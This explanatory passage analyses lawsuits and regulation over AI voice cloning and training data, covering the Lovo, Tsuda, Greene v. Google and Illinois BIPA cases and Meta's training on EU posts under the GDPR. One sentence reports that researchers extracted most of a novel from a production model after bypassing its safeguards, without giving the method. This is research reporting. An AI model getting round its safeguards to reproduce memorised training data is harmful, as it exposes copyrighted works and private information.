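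Lovo built its imitation from the actors' recordings, so one might object that it was hardly independent. That objection concerns the copying during training, which is an input claim. Oetken dismissed that claim because the actors alleged only that Lovo had used their voices "to train Genny", without explaining what training is, so he could not tell which of the copyright owner's rights Lovo might have infringed. He thought the actors could probably correct this by using public information about how AI models work, even without access to Lovo's software.

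Lovo also answered the training claim by pointing to Fiverr's standard terms, which let buyers use voice-overs forever and for any purpose except various kinds of commercials. The permitted purposes could include training, but the actors relied on the private messages, which had limited the recordings to academic research and test scripts. Lovo also mentioned fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without consent, but only in a single sentence, and Oetken left it free to argue the point fully later.

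Sage's claim over the investor presentation was simpler because Lovo had played part of her actual recording, but it covered only that clip, not the voice Lovo sold. Even playing the clip might have been lawful. *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that defendants generally win on fair use when they copy something to compare it with their own product in advertising.

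### The New York statute and the consumer claim

The actors' best claim was under sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, which forbid the use of a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent and allow that person to sue. Lovo's main defence was that legislators had amended the law in 2021 to cover digital replicas of dead people, and would have mentioned replicas of the living if they had wanted to cover those too. Oetken replied that legislators had no need to mention them, because New York's highest court had already held in 2018, in a case about a video game, that a computer-generated image could count as a person's "portrait". He applied the same reasoning to voices, and held that using an invented name did not make the sale of a voice lawful.

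Under the statute, people have only one year to sue from when the material first appears. Lovo first published the voices well over a year before the actors sued, which would normally defeat the claim. However, a new publication restarts the one-year period, and Genny could generate new speech in the actors' voices every day. Oetken thought this might make the claim timely, although the actors would need evidence that Genny had done so. A voice clone may therefore be easier to challenge years later than an old photograph left on a website.

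The consumer claim depended on the same statute, without which Lovo's promise to subscribers might have been true. Lovo had told them that they could use the clones commercially, but anyone who put one in an advertisement without the actor's written consent risked a claim under section 51, so subscribers received less than Lovo had promised.

Lehrman and Sage could bring the consumer claim as Lovo's competitors, even though they were not among the customers it had deceived. New York allows a competitor to sue if a company's deception of customers diverts business from that competitor. The actors could not base the claim on the assurances they had received on Fiverr, because they were selling their work there rather than acting as consumers.

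Both claims had weaknesses. According to *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, New York courts do not treat a product itself as a use for "trade", so the statute may apply to Lovo's advertisements but not to its sale of the clones. Those sales may have caused most of the actors' losses. The commentary also suggests that federal copyright law may pre-empt the consumer claim because it concerns a licence.

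### Promises in a chat window

Lovo argued that the Fiverr messages were too informal to bind it. New York requires a signed document for some agreements that the parties cannot complete within a year, and the limits on the recordings had no end date. Oetken accepted that chat messages could satisfy the rule, even if Lovo's representatives had used only screen names. The messages identified the recordings, the price and the restrictions, which was enough for the contract claim to continue.

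The actors also argued that the same broken promises were fraud. In New York, fraud damages cover what the victim lost on the deal, not what the victim might otherwise have earned. Lovo had paid the agreed price, and the actors had not shown that the recordings were worth more. They could not use the fraud claim to recover damages for lost future work or distress.

The plaintiffs also could not bring more general claims, because New York has no right of publicity outside the statute, and the statute displaces claims such as unjust enrichment over the use of someone's identity. New Yorkers had lost an unjust enrichment claim against Clearview for the same reason.

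### Bankruptcy

The actors filed a new version of the training claim on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits. Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the claim. The company went bankrupt before the hearing, which the court had set for 16 June 2026.

Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) states that the company filed on 27 May under Chapter 7 of American bankruptcy law, which has a trustee sell a company's assets to pay its creditors. The filing automatically halted lawsuits against Lovo and any attempt to collect money from it. Oetken paused the case the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. Those assets could not cover a large award to the actors, let alone payments to everyone whose voice Lovo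 may have used.

No court appears to have decided whether Lovo broke the law, including whether it infringed copyright by training Genny on the recordings. If the actors' account is true, they face something close to an enforcement gap, because New York law covers the harm but the company has little money to pay damages. The bankruptcy does not protect Lovo's subscribers, and Oetken thought they too could be liable under the Civil Rights Law. But the actors would have to find subscribers who had used the clones for advertising or trade, and sue each of them within the time limit.

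### The same clone without the statute or the promises

Unlike the actors, Orla Tierney, the fictional teacher whose voice a company cloned from a charity's recording, has no contract with the company and no narration business. Suppose the charity had posted a video of her reading, and the company sold her voice as Lovo sold Lehrman's. If she lived in New York, the missing contract would not matter much, because the Civil Rights Law requires written consent whether or not the two sides have dealt with each other. But she would probably lose the consumer claim, because the company would not be taking narration work from her.

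Suppose she lives in Kansas, one of four states where the U.S. Copyright Office found no right of publicity in 2024. If the company had obtained the recording from her by making the promises that Lehrman received, she could still sue it for breach of contract. She could not sue its subscribers for breach, because they had promised her nothing.

If the video were public and no statute applied, she would lose both claims. The consumer claim would also fail, because the company's promise of commercial rights would no longer be false on the ground Oetken relied on. Trademark law would not help, since nobody uses a teacher's voice to identify a product. Copyright law would still permit the imitation. A copyright claim over copying the video as input might succeed, but it would belong to the copyright owner, which may be the charity.

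A Kansas court could recognise a new claim without waiting for the legislature, much as a federal appeals court applying Californian law did for the singer Bette Midler. The company would probably argue pre-emption. The Federal Trade Commission could also investigate, but its case would be harder if the company, like Lovo, openly told customers that they were buying clones.

### The Tokyo ruling for Kenjiro Tsuda

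Japan has no statute that directly protects voices either, but a court there has recognised a right in them. Kenjiro Tsuda, who voices Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, sued TikTok's operator in November 2025 to demand the removal of at least 188 videos. According to Jiji Press' *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use*, the case is probably the country's first of its kind. An anonymous account called "Nanami" had used an AI voice very similar to his to narrate urban legends and conspiracy theories. The account earned between 500,000 and 750,000 yen a month, according to Park (2026), *日 '주술회전' 성우, 틱톡 상대로 "목소리도 지적재산권" 첫 판결 받았다*, a Korean news report.

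Tsuda relied on his publicity rights and on Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act. TikTok answered that the voice was a "generic male voice" and that the uploader claimed to have trained the AI on a friend (Amber V, 2026, *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*). By May 2026 the account was gone. TikTok said it no longer held the videos and that the court therefore had no reason to continue.

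The Tokyo District Court ruled on 30 September 2026. In the judgment, the presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, called the voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait", according to ABC News' *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026). She considered it an infringement of publicity rights to use Tsuda's voice without permission and with the obvious aim of exploiting its commercial appeal. But the court dismissed the demand for deletion because there was nothing left to delete. Tsuda therefore got no order against TikTok and none of the money the account had made. Later courts may give the discussion of publicity rights less weight because the court could have dismissed the case without it.

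The right would also be of limited use to someone like Tierney. KAI-YOU's *声優 津田健次郎の生成AI訴訟、東京地裁が棄却* (2026), a Japanese report, explains that publicity rights can protect a voice if it has the power to attract customers. An unknown teacher's voice probably lacks that power, though Tsuda's clearly has it. New York's statute has no such condition. Copyright is unlikely to protect such a voice in Japan either. Fukuoka and Sasaki's *生成AIによる肖像と声の無許諾利用への法的対応* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, explains that natural speech or singing hardly meets the legal definition of a creative work.

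Unlike Tsuda, who sued the platform that carried the videos, Lehrman and Sage sued the company that made and sold the clones. Companies like Lovo may also face claims in Japan. An advisory body to the Justice Ministry said in August 2026 guidance that publicity rights cover actors' voices. Park reports that the body also considers AI developers and providers potentially liable alongside the person who misuses a voice, depending on how serious the infringement is.

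## Copyright as a bar to other claims: Greene v. Google

Copyright law does not protect a person's voice, so the voice actors who sued Lovo had to rely mainly on New York law. A company in Lovo's position may argue that federal copyright law displaces the state claim. If a court agrees, copyright law blocks the state claim even though it does not protect the voice itself. Google used this argument against David Greene, a former host of National Public Radio's *Morning Edition*, who says one of Google's products speaks in his voice.

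### The two-part test

Section 301 of the US Copyright Act displaces, or pre-empts, state law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard Greene's case in San Francisco, explained the test in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). A court first asks whether the claim concerns the subject matter of copyright, which is essentially original works fixed in a tangible medium. It then asks whether the state right is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as reproducing, adapting or distributing a work. The Act pre-empts the claim only if both answers are yes.

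The subject matter of copyright is wider than what copyright protects. It includes both a history book and the facts in it, although anyone may repeat those facts. If an American state passed a law letting authors forbid others to retell the facts they had published, courts would probably hold that section 301 displaces it, because Congress deliberately left facts free for anyone to use. The rule makes sense for facts and ideas, but it can also leave people with no claim.

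Under the second part of the test, plaintiffs usually point to an extra element, meaning something they must prove that a copyright owner would not have to prove in an infringement suit. The extra element has to make the claim different in kind from a copyright claim. A breach of contract claim often survives because it depends on a promise, whereas a claim for "knowingly" copying a recording is still about copying.

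### Imitating a voice and reusing a recording

Ford's advertising agency had a licence to use one of Bette Midler's songs. When she declined to sing it, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. Midler sued, and in 1988 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let her claim go ahead. The court called a voice "more personal than any work of authorship" and held that copyright did not bar the claim.

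In *Laws v. Sony* (2006), the same court blocked a claim by the singer Debra Laws. Sony had obtained a licence to sample one of her recordings for a Jennifer Lopez song. Laws objected to the use of her voice, but Sony had used it only by reusing the recording. A California appeals court had reached a similar result in *Fleet v. CBS* (1996), where the actors' only complaint about the use of their identities was that CBS was distributing a film with their performances in it.

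A plaintiff can sometimes win even if the defendant used an existing work. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), surfers sued a clothing company for putting an old photograph of them in its catalogue. The photograph was copyrightable, but the Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because it concerned the surfers' likenesses, which the company was using to help sell clothes. According to *Laws*, the "crucial difference" is whether the claim is about the copyrightable work itself.

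As a result, someone like Orla Tierney would probably have no state law claim if the AI company sold the charity's recording of her, and only the copyright owner could object. Oddly, in a state that protects voices, she might have a claim if the company sold an imitation instead.

### Greene's complaint

NotebookLM is a Google program that answers questions about documents its users upload. Since September 2024 it can also turn the documents into a podcast in which two artificial hosts, a man and a woman, discuss them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Greene had never heard of the program when a former colleague emailed him that autumn to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google.

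Greene (2026), in *Complaint*, filed in a California state court on 23 January, accuses Google of training the male voice on his broadcasts and imitating his tone, cadence and mannerisms. He makes four claims under California law:

1. breach of the state's right of publicity statute;
2. breach of the right of publicity that California judges have developed without a statute;
3. unfair competition, because Google did not disclose that it had designed the voice to imitate his;
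4. unjust enrichment, because Google profited from his voice and persona.

Google denies using Greene's voice. Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice* quotes Google spokesman José Castañeda as saying NotebookLM's male voice is based on a paid professional actor.

Greene hired a voice recognition company to compare his voice with that of Google's artificial host. The company reported a confidence rating of 53–60% that Google had trained the software on his voice. The scale runs from −100% to 100%, so the figure is not a probability, and the company treats anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. It found little or no similarity between the artificial host and other National Public Radio hosts, which makes it less likely that the resemblance to Greene is only a shared public radio style.

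The test is better evidence of resemblance than of training. An actor who naturally sounds like Greene, or whom Google asked to sound like him, might produce a similar score. Google could settle the question by identifying the actor and producing the recordings, but a plaintiff can normally demand such evidence only after the lawsuit has begun.

### The dispute over which court should decide

Google moved the case to federal court on 2 March 2026. A defendant can't normally do this just because it has a federal defence to a state claim. Google relied on an exception called complete pre-emption, under which courts treat a claim as federal from the start if federal law entirely displaces the state law behind it. Pre-emption therefore became the central issue before any court had considered whether Google had imitated Greene.

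In its notice of removal, Google (2026) argued that all four claims were really about copying recordings. It could quote Greene's complaint, in which he accused the company of having "downloaded, copied, and/or otherwise imitated" his voice and of creating "a competing product derived from his works". He also asked the court to order Google to delete data acquired from him.

In April, Greene asked the federal court to send the case back (Greene 2026, *Plaintiff's Notice of Motion and Motion to Remand*). Breyer did so on 23 July. He found that each of the four claims concerned the use of Greene's voice or identity in the program's output. Any copying was only a means to that end. Greene might also have been able to sue for copyright infringement, but plaintiffs may choose which claims to bring.

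Google relied on a passage in *Laws* under which copyright displaces a voice claim if a copyrighted medium contains the "entirety" of the vocal performance. Breyer replied that a recording can contain a whole performance but never a whole voice, because the same voice can be used to say other things. Google also argued that *Midler* was different because the imitator was human. Breyer saw no reason why that mattered and described Greene's claims as "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

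Since Greene's claims were outside the subject matter of copyright, Breyer did not consider whether the state-law rights were equivalent to copyright. He also declined to hear an argument that Google had contradicted positions it took in other cases, because Greene had raised it too late and no court had accepted those positions.

A voice model's output does depend on its input, so a company can reasonably object that the same events look like copying or imitation depending on how a lawyer describes them. A second objection is that the Copyright Act expressly permits imitating sound recordings, so a state arguably should not forbid it. In *Midler*, the Ninth Circuit answered that this permission limits what owners of recordings can claim, whereas the singer's claim protected her identity and would have been the same if she had never made a record. That is a good answer for a celebrity whose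 voice the public recognises, but it is less convincing for someone whose voice matters to a company only as material for a model.

### The footnote on copying and the return to state court

Breyer limited his ruling in a footnote. Greene's unfair competition claim incorporated the rest of the complaint, including the allegations about training. Breyer wrote that copyright would pre-empt the claim to the extent that Greene meant the copying itself was unlawful or unfair. A claim about that copying would therefore have to be a copyright claim, and the copyright in a radio programme may well belong to the broadcaster.

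The footnote could cause trouble for Greene if Google did use an actor. In *Midler*, the appeals court held that California's publicity statute did not apply to an imitator, because the voice in the advertisement was the backing singer's, not Midler's, so she had to rely on the judge-made right. To keep his statutory claim, Greene may need to show that Google made the voice from his own recordings. But the more he relies on that copying, the closer he comes to the claim that Breyer thought copyright would block.

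Greene's judge-made claim does not have this problem, but *Midler* requires deliberate imitation of a distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Hiring an actor would not excuse Google if it had asked for someone who sounded like Greene. Greene would probably lose if Google had simply chosen an actor with a pleasant voice.

Breyer was also deciding only which court should hear the case. Google had to justify removing it to federal court, and federal judges resolve doubts about removal in favour of the state court. Defendants can generally still raise pre-emption as an ordinary defence after a case returns to state court.

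In October 2026 a California state judge overruled Google's demurrer (California's version of a motion to dismiss), so Google must answer the claims in court (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). The ruling does not establish that the voice is Greene's or that Google trained on his broadcasts.

### Scraping and X Corp. v. Bright Data

Pre-emption was more successful as a defence against X, the social media company formerly called Twitter. X sued Bright Data, a company that scrapes public web pages and sells the data, under X's terms of use and state law. In 2024 Judge William Alsup, of the same federal court as Breyer, held that copyright law pre-empted the claims over copying and selling the posts.

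Alsup applied conflict pre-emption, a different form of the rule, which displaces a state law that obstructs the purposes of a federal one. The users owned the copyright in their posts, and X had only a licence to display them. If X could forbid others to copy the posts, it would in effect run a private copyright system over other people's work, without the exceptions Congress had provided, such as fair use. X appears to have continued part of the lawsuit with reworked claims that scraping had strained its servers. Those claims do not depend on who may copy a post.

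That reasoning is persuasive against a platform, but it also weakens one of the few protections users had. Several platforms relied on their terms of use when they told Clearview to stop collecting photographs. If those terms cannot restrict copying, it is left to millions of individual copyright owners to object, and few of them will ever sue.

### Voiceprints and the Illinois lawsuits

In May 2026, journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators in Illinois sued Google, Meta and other technology companies over the training of voice models. They relied mainly on BIPA, the state's biometric privacy law. They object to the use of their recordings in training, whatever the resulting model sounds like. Unlike Greene, most of them do not claim that a product recognisably imitates them.

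Seven such plaintiffs sued Meta on 12 May 2026 on behalf of themselves and a proposed class (Marin, Rogers and colleagues, *Complaint*, 2026). They include Carol Marin, an investigative broadcaster with a five-decade career, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than two hundred audiobooks. The plaintiffs allege that Meta trained several models, including Voicebox and Audiobox, on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech. They say the training extracted voiceprints that remain encoded in the models' parameters, the numbers that determine what a model produces.

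The plaintiffs seek BIPA's fixed damages under each of five provisions, which could total $25,000 per person if the violations were intentional. They also want Meta to identify the sources of its training data, and to either destroy the models or retrain them without the unlawfully obtained voices.

Much of their evidence concerns what Meta knew. The company reportedly paid celebrities including Judi Dench and John Cena millions of dollars each to use their voices. It also kept a feature that dubs videos in the speaker's own voice out of Illinois and Texas, the two states where it had paid large sums over biometric data. These facts may show that Meta understood the legal risk, but they don't show that it used an audiobook by Dorcus.

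### Proving that a voice was in the training data

Marin and colleagues make important allegations "on information and belief", which American lawyers write when their clients believe something but cannot confirm it. They say Meta disclosed some religious recordings used for one speech model, but not the sources of the English speech used for Voicebox and Audiobox. Lehrman and Sage, by contrast, had sold their recordings directly to Lovo.

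A voice may also leave no audible trace in a model trained on millions of speakers. Greene can compare his broadcasts with the artificial host's voice, but a narrator whose audiobooks supplied a tiny share of the data may have contributed to every voice the model produces without any of them sounding like her.

Federal procedure makes the problem worse. A complaint must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, and a plaintiff normally can't compel the defendant to hand over documents until it does. A plaintiff may therefore need to know what is in the training data before a court will help them find out. Courts often accept allegations made on information and belief if the defendant holds the evidence, but plaintiffs still need to give reasons for believing them.

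The companies' objection has some merit, because without some such test, anyone with a recording online could sue every maker of a voice model and demand to inspect its data. Google set out the objection in detail in a related case, in which musicians are suing over its music generator, Lyria. In a June motion to dismiss, Google (2026) called the idea that it had trained on the plaintiffs' own works an "unsupported hypothesis". It said the voiceprint claim rested on a single paragraph, in which the plaintiffs argued that Google could not have built a model that sings without extracting representations of human voices.

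Google replied that the musicians' own account of training was evidence against their claim, since it described recordings that the company had anonymised, cut up and mixed together. The musicians had also called another Google model, Magenta RealTime, an "open-weights cousin" of Lyria. Anyone can download and inspect its 800 million parameters, yet the musicians had not found any voiceprints in them.

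That last argument is weaker than it seems. A model's parameters are not labeled, so failure to find a voiceprint among them is weak evidence that none exists, and Magenta RealTime is in any case a different model. But the musicians still have to support their own theory, and the difficulty of inspecting a model is not evidence for it.

Even if full disclosure of the training data proved that Google used the musicians' songs, they might still lose because the training produced nothing that BIPA counts as a voiceprint. Google says a voiceprint must be capable of identifying a person, and cites a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision that BIPA did not cover Meta's numerical "face signatures" because they could not identify people. Clearview's vectors are made to identify people, whereas a music model uses its numbers to generate sound.

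An output claim would face other obstacles. Illinois amended its publicity statute in 2025 to cover digital replicas of a person's voice. Google says the amendment applies only to recordings distributed to the general public, whereas Lyria sends each song only to the user who asked for it. Google also says that to be liable it would need actual knowledge of the replica, which it would rarely have when a program answers a user automatically. If courts accept both points, the amendment will offer little protection against companies that supply such programs, although a user who publishes the result might still be liable.

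### Pre-emption of biometric claims

Google also argues that copyright law pre-empts the musicians' BIPA claim. The musicians uploaded their songs to YouTube under terms that Google says allow it to use the songs for training. Google argues that a biometric claim would let them take back that permission. It cites *Bright Data* and a 2020 New York appeals ruling against the rapper 50 Cent, who had objected to another rapper's use of his recording.

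The argument has some force if the singer personally granted the licence and it covers training. It is harder to apply to a narrator whose publisher owns the recording. The publisher can license the book's copyright, but BIPA requires a release from the person whose voiceprint the company collects. A voiceprint is not a creative work, and copyright does not give its owner an exclusive right to collect one.

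A BIPA claim concerns input but is not necessarily about copying, so Breyer's distinction between input and output does not settle whether copyright bars it. A judge who looked only at the stage of development might treat it as a copyright claim. Asking what the state law protects would be more consistent with *Midler*, and BIPA protects people's control over data that can identify them.

Judges in Chicago must also follow the Seventh Circuit, which held in 1986 that copyright pre-empted baseball players' publicity claims over televised games. Google relies on that case. However, in 2005 the same court allowed a model to sue L'Oréal over the continued use of her photograph on hair products, because her claim concerned her identity. The later case is closer to a claim over a voice, although neither case involved biometric data.

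Google and Meta asked federal judges in late July 2026 to dismiss the voice lawsuits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Rulings on a different use of voices show that the outcome may depend heavily on the state. In June a federal judge refused to dismiss a BIPA case that accused Meta of collecting voiceprints from Messenger users, as MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026) reports. In September a California resident's claim over Messenger voiceprints, brought under an anti-hacking law, failed, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026). Both plaintiffs could point to their own use of Messenger to show how Meta might have obtained their voices, but a narrator can't do the same with a model whose training data are secret.

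## Training on people's posts: Meta AI in Europe

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train its AI on the public posts of Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union. These users therefore knew of the plan, while the Illinois narrators who are suing over voice models have to argue that their recordings were in the training data at all. It remained disputed whether data protection law allowed Meta's training and what people could demand afterwards.

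### What Meta planned and who could object

Meta first prepared to train its AI on Europeans' posts in June 2024, by changing its privacy policy. The privacy group noyb complained to authorities in eleven countries, and Meta postponed the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the training would go ahead. The company would use adults' public posts and comments, along with people's questions to its chatbot, to teach its models European dialects, humour and local knowledge. It would not use private messages with friends and family, or public data from the accounts of people under 18.

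"Public" covered everything whose visibility a user had not restricted, including old photos, videos and captions, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a guide from the data protection authority (DPA) of the German state of Hamburg. Meta would use this material to train both its own chatbot and Llama, a family of language models that other companies can use.

Users could object through an online form without giving a reason, but only to future training. Someone who objected in July could not undo training done in June, because nobody can yet reliably remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The objection also did not cover other people's posts. If a friend had posted a photograph of the objector, the Hamburg guide advised asking the friend to delete the photograph or to object too.

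In *AI hot mess*, a law professor's critical account of the German lawsuits, Pesch (2025) writes that nobody could object to the use of personal data in posts by institutions. If Orla Tierney's school put her portrait on its public Facebook page, she could ask the school to take it down, but there was no form she could use to keep it out of the training.

Meta did not notify people without an account, although they also appear in other people's posts. It offered them a separate form, which asked for more details and supporting documents. The Hamburg authority described the form as relating to data that Meta had collected from the public internet or licensed from other companies. According to Pesch, Meta had no process that let anyone, user or not, object to personal data shared through someone else's account.

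### Legitimate interest and its three steps

Meta did not ask for consent. It relied on Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which permits processing that is necessary for a *legitimate interest* of the controller or someone else, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, explained how this ground applies to AI in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A company has to pass three steps:

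1. The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real, not speculative. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary, which means that it serves the interest and that no less intrusive method would do. The amount of personal data matters here.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest.

For the third step, the Board told regulators to consider what people could reasonably expect. Relevant facts include whether the data were public, whether the person had any relationship with the company, and whether they knew the data were online. A company can strengthen its case by adding protections that the law does not already require. Meta's form is arguably one of these, since the GDPR normally requires people who object to give reasons relating to their own situation.

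### The Cologne ruling

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May 2025 for an urgent order blocking the training. Such associations can sue in Germany over data protection breaches that affect consumers, so no individual user had to bring a case. The judges heard the parties on 22 May and refused the order the next day, four days before Meta began training.

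The court accepted AI training as a legitimate interest. Mondaq's *AI vs Privacy* reports that the court also found the training necessary, because a less intrusive method would not work as well and Meta could hardly anonymise so much material. Moos (2025), in a conference presentation on the case, adds that the court saw no need to examine every data point separately.

In the balancing step, the judges counted it in Meta's favour that anyone could already view the posts and often find them with a search engine. Meta also said it would reduce the risk of identification by including names, telephone numbers, addresses and similar details only in unstructured fragments, though faces in photographs remained visible. The judges acknowledged that the measure did not anonymise the data but thought it lowered the overall risk. They did not believe that people generally expect their posts to be used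 for AI training, and relied on Meta's public announcement and the chance to object.

Sensitive data posed a harder problem because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, political opinions, religion or sexual life, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court applied this exception to users who had publicly posted such information about themselves.

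That exception cannot apply when a user writes about somebody else's illness. For those cases, the court held that the prohibition takes effect only once the person described asks for the data to be removed from the post or the training set. The judges were not entirely sure of this "activation" requirement and indicated that they would refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial.

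The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. The court read that rule as covering only the deliberate combination of data about the same user, so it did not apply to putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set.

The court rejected the association's claim rather than leaving it to another area of law. The ruling was provisional and followed only the brief review usual in urgent cases. It does not bind other courts, according to Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks*.

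### The critics and the later rulings

Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, called the decision "unbelievable". The law firm Freshfields (2025) found it convincing and consistent with the views of the Irish commission and the EDPB. Freshfields' argument applies to the three-step test but not to sensitive data, which the Board expressly left out of its opinion, according to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

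Pesch criticises the court's use of evidence as well as its legal reasoning. The court relied on informal statements by a Meta manager in California and gave weight to a one-page press release that the Irish commission issued the night before the hearing and that cited no provision of the GDPR. The judgment did not mention Llama, although the risks of a general-purpose model that outsiders can adapt are much harder to assess than those of a search function on Instagram. Pesch also reports that, at the hearing, the judges said Meta's plan would clearly violate the Digital Markets Act. That account comes from two people who were present, one of them on the association's side, and judges may change their minds after a hearing.

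The activation requirement is probably the weakest part of the ruling. It resembles the Court of Justice's treatment of search engines, whose operators need not check every page for sensitive data in advance but must respond when someone asks. A search engine operator can then remove the link, but once Meta has trained a model, a request can affect only later training. A person who has never used Facebook may not even know there is a request to make. The court's best counterargument is that no company could search billions of posts for every reference to a third party's health. The judges also pointed out that the EU legislature knew AI developers needed huge amounts of data when it passed the AI Act. That shows the legislature accepted large-scale training, but not that it meant to suspend Article 9 until somebody complained.

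A Dutch foundation, SOMI, tried again in June 2025, after the training had begun. The Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed its application on 12 August, finding that the matter was not urgent because SOMI had known of the plan since April and waited too long. SOMI had replied that Meta kept changing its description of the training. Pesch objects that a lawsuit against continuing conduct differs from one against a future plan. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful.

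According to Pesch's two witnesses, Hamburg's regulator told the Cologne court that he would start his own urgent procedure, but after the ruling he dropped the idea in favour of a common European position. No court appears to have decided the main question after a full trial.

### Does a model contain personal data?

What people can demand after training depends on whether the finished model still contains information about them. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that it does not. A language model breaks text into small pieces called tokens and learns numerical relationships between them. The name "Mia Müller", for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". On this view, the model keeps no record of Müller, only a tendency for "ller" to follow "Mü" in certain contexts.

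The regulator knew that researchers had made models reproduce training data, but he said such attacks take expertise and often require access to the original data to check whether the output is real. Under EU case law, information is personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort.

It followed that storing a model is not processing of personal data, and that people may demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not for the model. It also followed that a company may lawfully use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully.

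The EDPB rejected the general answer five months later. In its view, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract data about the people in the training set, and that ordinary queries could produce such data, intentionally or not. Regulators decide model by model and must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The company has to document its claim that the model is anonymous.

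Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that most language models memorise some training data, and that even a small amount of personal data typically brings the model itself under data protection law. The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a narrower view in *Language models with and without personal data*. It says that a model contains only the few personal data it memorised because they occurred often in the training material, and that a prompt gives access to them.

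Newer evidence favours the EDPB's position over Hamburg's. As Pesch summarises, researchers extracted training data from GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude in 2025, and extraction studies since 2021 have recovered personal contact details as well as near-verbatim texts. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3 without having to bypass any safeguards. They recovered about 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1.

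These results show that extraction can be cheap, although a famous novel appears online in countless copies and a private person's illness may appear once. BfDI (2025), the office of Germany's federal data protection commissioner, also states that models can reproduce personal information verbatim. Hamburg's regulator himself reportedly abandoned the "no personal data" view at the Cologne hearing. (Whether a model contains copies of works is a separate question for copyright law.)

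### How far a right of erasure reaches

If a model is anonymous, a person's right of erasure ends at the training set and the chatbot's outputs. If it is not, the right can extend to the model, and its developer has to explain how it will comply. The EDPB distinguishes three situations after unlawful training:

| Situation | Consequence for using the model |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and the company that trained it also uses it | Regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful |
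| The model contains personal data, and another company uses it | The second company should have checked, in proportion to the risk, whether the model came from unlawful training |
| The developer has made the model anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, unless that involves new personal data |

Hamburg's paper would in effect place every language model in the last row. On either view, a regulator can still punish the unlawful training itself. The EDPB also mentions stronger measures, from deleting part of the training set to deleting the whole model where that is proportionate.

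One person's data is unlikely to lead a regulator to order the deletion of a model that cost hundreds of millions of euros. The alternatives are to leave the data out of the next model and to filter the current model's outputs, which hides the information without erasing it. The person also needs some evidence that the model holds information about them in particular, because a model may fail the EDPB's test by memorising the telephone numbers of a few thousand people while retaining nothing recognisable about the rest.

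### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants legislation to settle the legal ground for training. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that included a new GDPR article on legitimate interest in AI. Agence Europe (2026) reported in April that a draft from the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, rejected the article, although the EU's data protection bodies had been willing to accept it with safeguards. On 21 October 2026, however, the Council agreed on a position that restored it as Article 88bis.

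Under that text, companies could develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, and people could object to any use of their data for AI, whatever the legal ground. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German analysis, says the balancing test would remain. noyb's *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) reads the text as a general permission that would also cover people who were never customers and data entered decades ago. KIberblick's reading fits the text better, because the text refers to Article 6(1)(f), which includes the balancing test. But noyb has reason to worry that courts would give companies' interests more weight after such an express endorsement, as the Cologne judges did with the AI Act.

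The new exception would not let companies deliberately collect health data or other sensitive data. If a company found that its training material incidentally included such data, it would have to delete them or, where that was technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from others. This could help third parties more than the Cologne ruling does, because the company would have to act even if no one had asked it to, though it would not help much if the company never looked for the data.

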